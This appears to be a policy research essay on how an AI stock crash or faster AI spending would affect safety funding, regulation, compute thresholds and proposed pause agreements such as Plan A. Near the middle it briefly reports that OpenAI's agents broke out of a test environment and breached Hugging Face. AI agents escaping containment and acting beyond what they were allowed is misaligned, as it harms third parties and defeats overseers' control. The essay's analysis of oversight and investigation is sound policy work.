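Much of the money for AI safety comes from people who became rich from technology companies. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the field's largest funder. Most of the money it has given away came from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Future donations will depend more directly on AI companies. Anthropic has put 5% of its shares into a charitable fund, and its employees have pledged shares of their own, which the company matches.

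*'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) gives the combined value at several share prices. The last row extends the calculation to half the November 23 price.

| Anthropic share price | Value of the fund, employee pledges and match |
|---|---|
| $95 (first day of trading) | $156B |
| $87.64 (November 23) | $144B |
| $83 (initial offering) | $136B |
| $43.82 | $72B |

These totals exclude the promise by Anthropic's seven founders to give away 80% of their shares. The company's prospectus describes this promise as voluntary and revocable. In October, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) valued it at the latest private share price. A month later it was worth $112 billion at the offering price.

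Most of these donors cannot protect themselves from a crash yet, because employees may have to wait up to 180 days after the offering to sell their shares, and the founders up to a year. A crash in early 2027 would come before most of them could sell. The fund would also gain more from a rise in Anthropic's value than it would lose from an equal fall. Anthropic's board may add another 2% of the company to the fund for every 50% rise in value, so a 50% rise could double the fund, while a 50% fall would halve it.

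In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and breached the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit with a $36.6 million grant from Coefficient Giving, to investigate. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* warns that if AI shares fall, the budget for this kind of scrutiny will shrink just as the case for it grows stronger.

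That is true of a crash in which AI progress doesn't slow. If progress slows as well, the danger is further away and each year's work is less urgent. The usual defense of safety donors who hold AI shares is that they have the most money when AI advances fastest, which is when the field needs it most. This assumes that share prices follow AI progress, and in early November 2026 they did not. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) report in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* that technology shares fell sharply on fears that the Democrats' election victory would slow data center construction. In the same week, METR published its finding that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed.

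A simple calculation shows when extra time makes up for lost money. Suppose AI spending and safety budgets both halve at the start of 2028.

- **If all progress depends on compute growth,** the time left before AI systems can do year-long tasks grows from about 17 months to 41. Half the budget over 41 months pays for as much work as the full budget would in 20, so the field gains slightly.
- **If half of progress depends on it,** the time left grows from about 11 months to 14. Half the budget then pays for only 7 months of work at the old rate, and the field loses more than a third.

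AI safety lost a major funder in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the main backers of effective altruism, a movement that supports much AI safety work. Todd expects an AI crash to tighten funding less than FTX's collapse did. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs an animal welfare charity, says in Pollard (2026), *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, that effective altruists learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder.

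Coefficient Giving directed over $200 million from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation in 2025, more than double the 2024 amount, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*. But having more funders only partly protects against an AI crash, because donors who all hold Anthropic shares offer little more protection than a single donor.

Even so, a crash might leave the field better funded than it was in 2025, because so much of the promised money is new. In a widely cited projection, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimates new giving from AI wealth at about $37 billion a year. If the underlying assets halved and donors still gave away 10% a year, they would give more than $18 billion annually, though only part of it would go to AI safety. Organizations that hire and sign leases now because they expect the full amount are in the most danger.

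### Opinion and legislation

Todd also worries that after a crash, people who had warned about AI would look like alarmists who fell for a bubble, and that new laws would be harder to pass for some years. According to *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble*, companies such as OpenAI have used the danger of AGI to excite investors, so people who lose money may see all talk of that danger as salesmanship.

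Forecasters could respond to a slowdown in ways that make matters worse. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* warns that they may keep moving their dates back, as Elon Musk has done every year with self-driving cars, or explain the slowdown in a way that makes their forecasts look right, for example by crediting safety measures. Anthropic's executives predicted AI systems at the level of Nobel Prize winners by late 2026 or early 2027, and Transformer's *Nine AI predictions for 2026* (2026) warns that a miss would damage the company's credibility.

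The last two years suggest that credibility is lost only when AI progress looks slow, and that it can return quickly. Many experts became skeptical of short timelines during 2025, according to 80,000 Hours. In early 2026, many suddenly began to predict an imminent intelligence explosion. Expert opinion seems to have followed AI capabilities more closely than it followed investor sentiment.

The sell-off of November 2026 is a further test. The Nasdaq fell 10% in the week to November 20, its steepest weekly drop since 2020, and its member companies lost over $4 trillion in value (Croucher, 2026, *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*). Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, describe what policymakers did that week. A report commissioned by California's governor proposed letting the state order emergency shutdowns and cap recursive self-improvement,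 in which AI systems build their own successors. The governor-elect promised to start work on it in January, and in Congress, Representative Lori Trahan outlined a stronger version of a federal AI safety bill.

The fall in share prices had no visible effect on any of this. This is limited evidence, because the market recovered part of its losses the following Monday and METR's findings were frightening people at the time. A two-year crash during which AI systems stopped improving would be a harder test.

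Public concern about AI is also already high. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites polls from September 2026 in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. About 60% of the electorate thought AI executives were telling the truth about real dangers, so most voters did not see the executives' warnings as a sales pitch.

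In the November elections, voters in 40 of the 41 jurisdictions with a ballot measure on data centers opposed unchecked development. Croucher cites research showing that data centers raise electricity prices, more for households than for businesses, and suggests that slower building might ease the backlash. Less construction could therefore reduce support for AI regulation even if share prices never fell.

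### Companies and their safety staff

A crash would weaken some companies more than others. Google and Meta have income from other businesses. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its public offering and another $26 billion privately, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). The total is about one and a half times what its contracts require it to pay in the year after September 2026. Anthropic could get through 2027 without new investors, though its later commitments are larger. OpenAI, which is still losing money, would run into financial trouble sooner.

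Companies short of cash lay people off, and safety teams are vulnerable because they bring in little revenue. But AI companies have cut safety work in good years too. In 2024, during the boom, OpenAI disbanded the team it had set up to control superintelligent AI. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees in October 2026, and that one of them believes they lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. A crash would add pressure to cut safety teams, but whether a team survives depends heavily on what the company's leaders want.

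Outside safety organizations could hire some of the people who leave. According to Transformer, many skilled developers were looking for work after the dot-com crash, at lower salaries than during the boom. Idle chips might also become cheap enough for safety organizations to run larger experiments. Hiring and experiments would still take money, though, and their donors would have less of it.

Weaker companies might also merge or turn to the government. In a scenario in *The future of AI*, by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, a very large training run disappoints in 2027, AI shares plunge, and smaller firms fold or become consultancies, leaving only the largest companies well placed to survive. Regulators would then have fewer but more powerful companies to watch. In an alternative ending, the same training run succeeds after years of stagnation, and policymakers largely overlook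 what it means. A long quiet period could leave governments less prepared for a sudden advance.

Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) says AI companies might turn to defense and national security contracts, because government spending is more reliable. That would make regulation harder, since officials would be restricting their own supplier. But a slowdown could also help officials regulate, because a government that rescues a company can demand concessions such as outside inspections.

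### Whether a crash is an opening for regulation

Todd treats a crash mainly as a risk that safety organizations should plan for. A 50% fall in AI shares might lengthen Todd's timelines by a couple of years but would hardly change how much effort Todd thinks AI safety deserves. The damage would come from tighter funding, lost credibility and falling morale, each of which could make the others worse.

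Remmelt (2025), in *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, argues that AI companies are hard to restrict while they are rich and admired, and that a crash would be an opportunity to do so. Remmelt expects that after a crash, executives would be short of money and distracted, journalists would turn against them, and the public would be angry about the waste. Remmelt prefers acting then to waiting for an AI disaster to persuade people, because nobody knows when a disaster will come and by then the systems may already be very dangerous.

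Remmelt also thinks the safety community, as it stands, could not use such an opening, because many of its members work inside institutions that expect AI to become powerful soon, and they would lose their audience. The community also has few people who can build alliances with other groups that have grievances against AI companies, and little experience of civil disobedience. A reader of *We’re not prepared for an AI market crash* objected that the post never says what anyone should do about this. Another, Karthik Tadepalli, thought Remmelt underestimated the chance that the US government would prop up AI companies, and did not expect a crash if it gave them nearly as much as they needed.

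**The politics of 2026 are a reason not to wait for a crash.** The AI industry lost political ground that year while its revenue was still growing fast. Leading the Future, a political fund that began with more than $100 million from industry backers, reported no new donations for the third quarter (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). By then, weeks before the sell-off, funds that support AI safety had become a major force.

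A crash would also weaken some advocates of regulation. Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, and might then give less. But some safety groups might speak more freely. Dan Hendrycks, who signed an open letter criticizing Anthropic in November, said that many safety groups privately agreed with the letter but feared for their relationships or future funding.

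Remmelt's view has some historical support. The historian Margaret O'Mara, whom Transformer interviewed, points to the rules that Franklin Roosevelt's government introduced after the Great Depression began. Congress also acted quickly in July 2002, passing the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on corporate accounting days after the telecom company WorldCom filed for bankruptcy. But these laws mostly dealt with what had cost people their savings, and Sarbanes-Oxley did not regulate what telecom companies could build.

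After an AI crash, the obvious targets for regulation would be the financial arrangements behind it. Transformer reported in January 2026 that technology companies had moved more than $120 billion of data center spending off their balance sheets. Rules about that debt would not make AI systems safer. Supporters of safety laws would have to attach them to the financial reforms and have draft language ready when Congress started writing.

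Todd's view holds up better, at least for the next two years. A crash would almost certainly mean less money, while the political opportunity is speculative, and Remmelt's own account suggests that few people could use it. If Lifland and colleagues are right to expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, an opportunity after a crash in 2028 would also come too late for the most important decisions.

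### Preparations that cost little

Donors can reduce their exposure cheaply by setting aside the next two years of grants in government bonds. Take a donor with $100 million in AI shares who plans to give $10 million a year, and who moves $20 million into bonds. Ignoring interest and the grants themselves, the donor's position after a large move in share prices would be:

| | All in AI shares | $20M in bonds |
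|---|---|---|
| Shares halve | $50M | $60M |
| Shares double | $200M | $180M |

The donor gives up a tenth of the total in the good case, but in the bad case two years of grants are safe and nobody has to sell shares when prices are lowest. Anthropic's employees can do this once they are free to sell, probably in spring 2027.

Safety organizations can ask for multi-year grants in dollars instead of shares, and keep at least a year's expenses in cash. They may grow a little more slowly as a result, but the reserves let them hire when companies are laying off researchers.

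Forecasters can say now that a crash is possible and that it would be weak evidence against rapid AI progress. Todd recommends this, and also being more careful about hyping what AI will do in the short term, so that the case for AI safety does not seem to depend on short-term progress. Both take little effort, but they work only if people do them before share prices fall.

Legislators and campaigners can draft bills that make sense for existing AI systems, such as protection for whistleblowers or outside investigation of serious incidents. The breach of Hugging Face justifies such an investigation whatever happens to investment. Officials can also decide in advance what safety conditions they would attach to rescuing a failing AI company, since a government will have only days to consider them once negotiations begin.

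## What faster spending would change, and which measures hold in both cases

Spending can also grow faster than a plan assumed, as it did in 2026. Faster spending leaves less time for safety work, though it does not threaten that work's funding as a crash does. It also changes how many developers can train powerful models, and how many models fall under rules that legislators wrote for a handful.

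### Less time than planned

How much time a government loses to faster spending depends on which spending path it planned for. If it expects flat spending after 2027 and spending instead grows 70% a year, the effect depends on how much AI progress comes from compute growth. If all of it does, AI systems do year-long tasks about nine months earlier than the government expected, and ten-year tasks about three years earlier. If half of it does, they do year-long tasks one month earlier and ten-year tasks five months earlier. A government that had planned for the trend path would lose eight months at most.

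An overshoot at least shows up in capex a year or two ahead, while METR's finding at Anthropic came with much less notice. Sarma and colleagues recommend planning safety and security measures for the shorter of the plausible timelines, because they think being unprepared for a dangerous capability is far worse than building the means to test for it too early.

### More developers, or two or three

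Extra money can spread compute among many companies or concentrate it in a few. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) shows in three scenarios how much this matters. It counts "notable" models, meaning those that are highly cited, widely used, expensive to train or otherwise important.

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware cost of the largest training cluster, 2030 | $30B | $200B | $1T |
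| New notable models in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Those using over a tenth of the largest run's compute | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
| Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

The aggressive scenario combines very high spending with many competitors, and none of the spending paths used here is high enough to fund both. Epoch AI calculates that the scenario's training runs would need up to $13 trillion of hardware by 2030. With the same 70% and 65% shares as before, the nine cloud companies on the high path would buy about $5 trillion of AI hardware from 2027 through 2030, and much of that would serve customers.

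If the largest cluster costs $1 trillion, the high path's hardware purchases in 2030 would pay for about two of them. At $200 billion each, they would pay for nearly ten. Spending above projections would therefore concentrate compute if the leaders' clusters grow faster than total spending, and spread it among more developers if they don't. Two or three developers would be easier to inspect than ten, but harder to restrain if the government depends on them. With ten, the risk would depend most on the least careful developer.

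### Rules tied to a fixed amount of compute

Several laws and proposals use training compute to decide which models need oversight. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties such as risk assessment and incident reporting. An American executive order required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP until the government revoked it. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which set numerical thresholds. Those four would impose outright bans starting at 10²⁴, 10²⁵ and, in two cases, 10²⁷ FLOP.

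Grok 4 was trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is already 50 times the European threshold, and it would be illegal under two of the four proposals.

Epoch AI expected about 10 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2026, 80 by 2028 and more than 200 by 2030. It estimated the largest training run in each year from investment, price-performance and the length of the run, then assumed that the training compute of other models would be distributed below the largest as it has been since 2010. The first model above 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025.

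#### The count so far

The forecast is hard to check against 2026 because developers disclose so little. For some models, Epoch AI has had to use benchmark scores to judge whether training compute could have passed a given level.

*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) puts leading training runs in 2026 at about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, less than Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4 a year earlier. In Epoch AI's median scenario, training compute grows 4.6-fold a year, which would take the largest runs from Grok 4's level to more than 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of 2026. Even the lower estimate is three times the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold. If each of the five leading developers trained two models above the threshold in 2025 and two in 2026, there would be 20, which is between the conservative and median forecasts for the start of 2027. This is an order-of-magnitude guess, but it does not suggest that the median forecast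 was badly wrong.

A regulator's count could be higher than Epoch AI's, because Epoch AI treats models built from the same training run as one. It counts DeepSeek's V3 and R1 once, for example, while a law might count every version a company releases.

#### Why the count rises even if spending stalls

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP is no longer a large purchase. At a third of its peak speed, an H100 performs about 5.7 × 10²¹ FLOP in 100 days, so finishing the run in that time takes about 17,500 H100s, or about 0.1% of the AI chips operating at the end of 2025. At $1.50 an hour each, the price large customers paid that year, the run costs about $63 million. At $4.50 an hour, the price in SpaceX's 2026 deal with Google, it costs about $190 million. If compute per dollar improves 30% a year from the 2025 price, the run will cost about $17 million in 2030.

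This is why 61 models are above the threshold by 2030 even in the conservative scenario, in which investment levels off. Spending matters much more for thresholds near the frontier. The first model passes 10²⁸ FLOP in 2027 in the aggressive scenario, but not until 2029 in the conservative one.

The number of models above the lower European threshold will grow faster. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the AI governance research center GovAI, forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. As a precedent, Epoch AI's *Tracking Large-Scale AI Models* reports that only two models had used more than 10²³ FLOP in 2020, and that developers released over 40 at that scale in 2023 alone.

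Raising the threshold as the frontier moves could exempt dangerous models, because a model far behind the frontier can still become better at helping someone build a weapon. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, training with 10²⁶ FLOP in 2030 will achieve what took more than 10²⁸ in 2025. Developers can also avoid a threshold by using more compute when the model runs. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives an example in which a capability that would take 10²⁶ FLOP of training needs only 10²⁴ if the model makes many attempts or reasons at greater length. None of the existing thresholds counts the compute used to run a model.

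A better rule would have two levels. A low, fixed threshold would trigger light duties, such as registering the model and testing it for a few specific dangers. Full reviews would apply to models above a tenth of the largest known training run. In Epoch AI's scenarios, that means 3 to 56 new models in 2030, with a median of 11, a number a regulator can plan for. However, the regulator would have to know the size of the largest run. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), neither the EU nor the United States has set up an independent technical way to check the figures that developers report.

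### An agreement to pause while compute keeps growing

Faster spending also affects any attempt to stop. The most detailed proposal is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. The AI Futures Project calls it a recommendation and not a prediction. The plan runs as follows:

1. In 2029 the United States and China agree not to race to superintelligence. They take joint control of new chips and let chip makers sell only to licensed customers.
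2. They locate existing chips from sales records and from data centers too large to hide. The group estimates that this would find 98.5% of them.
3. The chips go into data centers that each side can audit, and developers publish how they train their models.
4. Both countries raise a shared ceiling on AI capability until about 2035, then pause when AI matches the top human experts.
5. Those AI systems help researchers work out how to make more powerful ones safe, and development restarts in 2040.

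Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains why the pause can't last indefinitely. Arms agreements tend to fall apart, and the Iran nuclear deal barely lasted two years. A country could also secretly train a dangerous model on the 1.5% of chips that inspectors missed. The group thinks this would take more than a decade. Meanwhile, better chips and algorithms would keep reducing the hardware needed.

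In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo and his coauthors put the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5% to 20%. Even if it happens, Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe. A comment in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that defends the plan's modeling gives about a 50% chance that the deal dissolves or seriously weakens before 2040.

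#### What happens if the deal breaks

Plan A holds back software but lets hardware grow, so if the deal broke down, the race would restart with far more compute. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, calculates that compute would grow about 100-fold from 2030 to 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, about five times as fast. At that rate, an explosion that would take a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

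The 100-fold figure requires compute to grow about fivefold a year, far faster than on any of the earlier spending paths. Plan A reaches that rate because AI makes the economy grow explosively. The same rule gives much smaller effects on the ordinary spending paths.

| Compute growth during the first three years of a pause | Increase in compute | A one-year intelligence explosion would take |
|---|---|---|
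| Spending cut by half | 2.5× | about 6 months |
| Trend continues | 7.6× | about 3 months |
| Faster than trend | 11× | about 2 months |
| Plan A | 100× | about 2 weeks |

The plan's safeguard is that each country could destroy the compute the other builds after the deal. The United States would build its new data centers in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, where a rival could strike them without starting a war. Forethought doubts that a government would act in time, or at all. If one country cheats, the other has to choose between racing and a response that would destroy most of both countries' new industry, and the cheater may already have copied its models elsewhere.

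Forethought leans toward the opposite, freezing chip production and letting software improve slowly. A hardware freeze can be lifted later, but nobody will want to demolish data centers that turn out to be dangerous. The AI Futures Project also has a good reason for preferring hardware, since a very large model that reasons in readable text is probably easier to keep safe than a small, efficient one whose reasoning nobody can follow. A freeze on new chips would conflict with contracts like Anthropic's, which commit it to paying $452 billion before the end of 2030. Forethought's version gets harder to choose as companies promise to buy more.

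#### Gan's agreement clock

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Li Gan (2026) works out how long two rivals would keep to a pause if each could cheat. The leader is six months ahead. If it stops and the follower does not, the follower takes 12 months to catch up, because most of its progress comes from copying the leader, and it has less to copy as the gap closes.

The leader has those 12 months to notice a secret program and restart its own. In a pause that both countries respect, the gap in capability stays the same, but compute doubles every six months. A secret program that starts later therefore has more chips and needs less time to catch up. It needs 8.6 months if it starts a year into the pause, and 5.7 months if it starts after two years.

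Gan then asks whether inspections can deter cheating at a price that both countries would accept. In the base case, each country's payoff is 2.5 if both keep the pause, 3.2 if it cheats and the other side does not respond in time, and 1.0 if both race. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of being caught in time reaches:

> (3.2 − 2.5) ÷ (3.2 − 1.0) = 32%

If inspectors would detect a secret program at an average rate of *m* times a month, the chance that they find it within *w* months is 1 − *e*^(−*mw*). A 32% chance requires *m* × *w* = 0.383, so a shorter response time requires more inspection. Inspection lowers each country's payoff by 27 × *m*, and neither will accept a loss greater than the 1.5 it gains by avoiding a race. That limits *m* to about 0.056, so the response time must be at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below 6.9 months after month 18.9,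 and from then on at least one country would rather race than accept enough inspection.

| Change to the base case | Last month in which both countries would cooperate |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| Inspection costs half as much | 31.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
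| Inspection costs twice as much | never |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | never |

Matched safety research helps because it makes cooperation safer and therefore more valuable. The 31.8-month limit comes instead from the length of Gan's pause, which is 36 months. After month 31.8, the scheduled restart would come before a cheater could catch up.

**Gan assumed these inputs rather than measuring them.** No evidence supports the values used for survival, control over AI or the cost of inspection, and the 12-month catch-up time comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. The model also treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss. In Gan's simulation, a leader that waits and restarts on schedule still reaches top-expert AI first, so a country that cared only about getting there first would have less reason to fear cheating. The months in the table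 are most useful for comparing agreements.

The direction of the compute effect is more trustworthy, and it implies that the agreement depends on the spending path. In Gan's model, compute quadruples every year, about twice the growth factor of the trend path. The last two rows below show the results of a simplified version of Gan's equations with slower compute growth and everything else unchanged.

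| Compute growth per year | Leader six months ahead | Two equal countries, where a 12-month lead is decisive |
|---|---|---|
| 16× | 10.9 months | about 8 months |
| 4× | 18.9 months | 12.4 months |
| 1.9× (trend path) | about 36 months | about 23 months |
| 1.6× (Plan A, 2034–2040) | about 49 months | about 32 months |

Plan A's five-year pause would outlast all of these. The right-hand column fits it better, because the plan lets China nearly catch up by 2035. To last until 2040, the pause would need much cheaper inspection than Gan assumes, a tighter limit on compute, or an earlier restart. A pause itself could also slow spending, if investors lose interest in chips for models that nobody is allowed to improve. Gan's model leaves out this effect.

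### Measures worth taking on every path

Some measures are useful whether spending exceeds projections or falls short of them. Sarma and colleagues list technical expertise in government, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways to track their progress, and forums for international coordination. Governments will need all of these at once if AI advances quickly, and will have acquired them early if it advances slowly.

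That argument can justify too much. Sarma and colleagues point out that almost any precaution looks worthwhile when compared with a catastrophe, while the harm from bad rules, such as compliance burdens that only large companies can bear, is easy to overlook. A fair test is whether a measure would still be worthwhile if AI progress stalled in 2028.

**Records of where AI chips are would be useful in both cases.** They would help enforce export controls even without a treaty, and they are cheaper to compile while there are fewer chips. Plan A's inspection equipment would add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of a new data center. If the nine cloud companies spend about $1 trillion on AI in 2027, the equipment would cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year, and less if spending drops. It would take one to two years to develop, so a government that might want a deal in 2029 should start funding its development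 in 2027.

**The case for a minimum share of compute for safety research is less clear-cut.** In Gan's model, a leader that raises the share from 5% to 25%, taking the compute from customers, keeps its full lead and cuts the chance of a global catastrophe from 80% to 57%. Those percentages depend on an assumed scenario, and the gain almost disappears if the follower builds equally dangerous systems after the leader has finished. Lost sales would also leave the leader with less money for chips, though it could probably raise prices if customers were already waiting for capacity.

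Other measures are worth much more on one path than on another. Kokotajlo suggests limiting developers to 20% of their compute for research. That would cut research compute by a factor of 2.5 at a company that now uses 50%. If the company's total compute grows fourfold a year, its research compute returns to the earlier level in eight months. At 1.9-fold growth it takes 17 months, so the same limit causes a delay about twice as long after a slowdown. The leader Gan describes can pause alone for at most 12 months before the follower overtakes it.

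### Deciding in advance what would change the plan

Sarma and colleagues recommend asking how a forecast changes under different levels of investment, because officials learn little from a probability alone about what their decisions would do. They also want governments to agree in advance on triggers for reassessing their plans, such as AI systems completing multiweek software projects on their own or AI automating more than half of AI research.

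The first is close. If a multiweek project means at least 80 hours of work, it is 1.6 doublings beyond the 27 hours METR measured in November, and the current trend reaches 80 hours around May 2027. For the second, the rough estimate based on Davidson's figures put automation at a little under 40% in October.

They also warn against triggers that set off a response automatically. AI has passed professional exams and beaten benchmarks designed to last for years, but policy hardly changed, partly because people could not agree on what each result meant. A sensible compromise is to set in advance the threshold that would prompt a meeting, who monitors it and when the meeting would take place, and let the people at the meeting decide how to respond. Annual reviews would be too slow, and most of the figures below are published every quarter. The thresholds are judgments, and anyone using them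 should write down their own before the next figures come out.

| Signal and latest reading | If it runs ahead | If it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| **Capex guidance** of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft: $720–740B for 2026 | Over $1.2T for 2027: switch to the high path and review fixed compute thresholds that year | Under $850B: switch to the low path, and postpone only the dates that depend on compute |
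| **Chip deliveries,** in computing power: growing about 2.5× a year | Over 3×: plan for shorter pauses and finish the chip records first | Under 1.5×: expect the leaders' compute to slow once they can no longer take a larger share |
| **GPU rental prices:** about $4.50 an hour in a 2026 deal, up from $1.20–1.50 | Rising: assume that each dollar of capex buys less compute | Falling, with idle chips: expect more small developers to cross the thresholds |
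| **Revenue** of Anthropic and OpenAI: about $131B a year | Over $260B by the end of 2027: keep at least the central path | OpenAI flat and Anthropic growing under 50% a year in mid-2027: move most of the weight to the low path |
| **Time horizon:** 27 hours | 80 hours before May 2027: start every safety measure that takes a year or more to prepare | Under 80 hours at the end of 2027: give more weight to forecasts in which progress depends on compute |

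The signals will sometimes conflict. When they do, the time horizon should be the guide to how urgent safety work is, because it measures what AI systems can already do. Capex guidance and chip deliveries are better for questions about 2028 and later, such as how many developers a regulator will have to inspect or how long a pause could last. If capex guidance for 2027 is low while the time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, a government should expect fewer companies at the frontier but should not allow itself more time for safety work.
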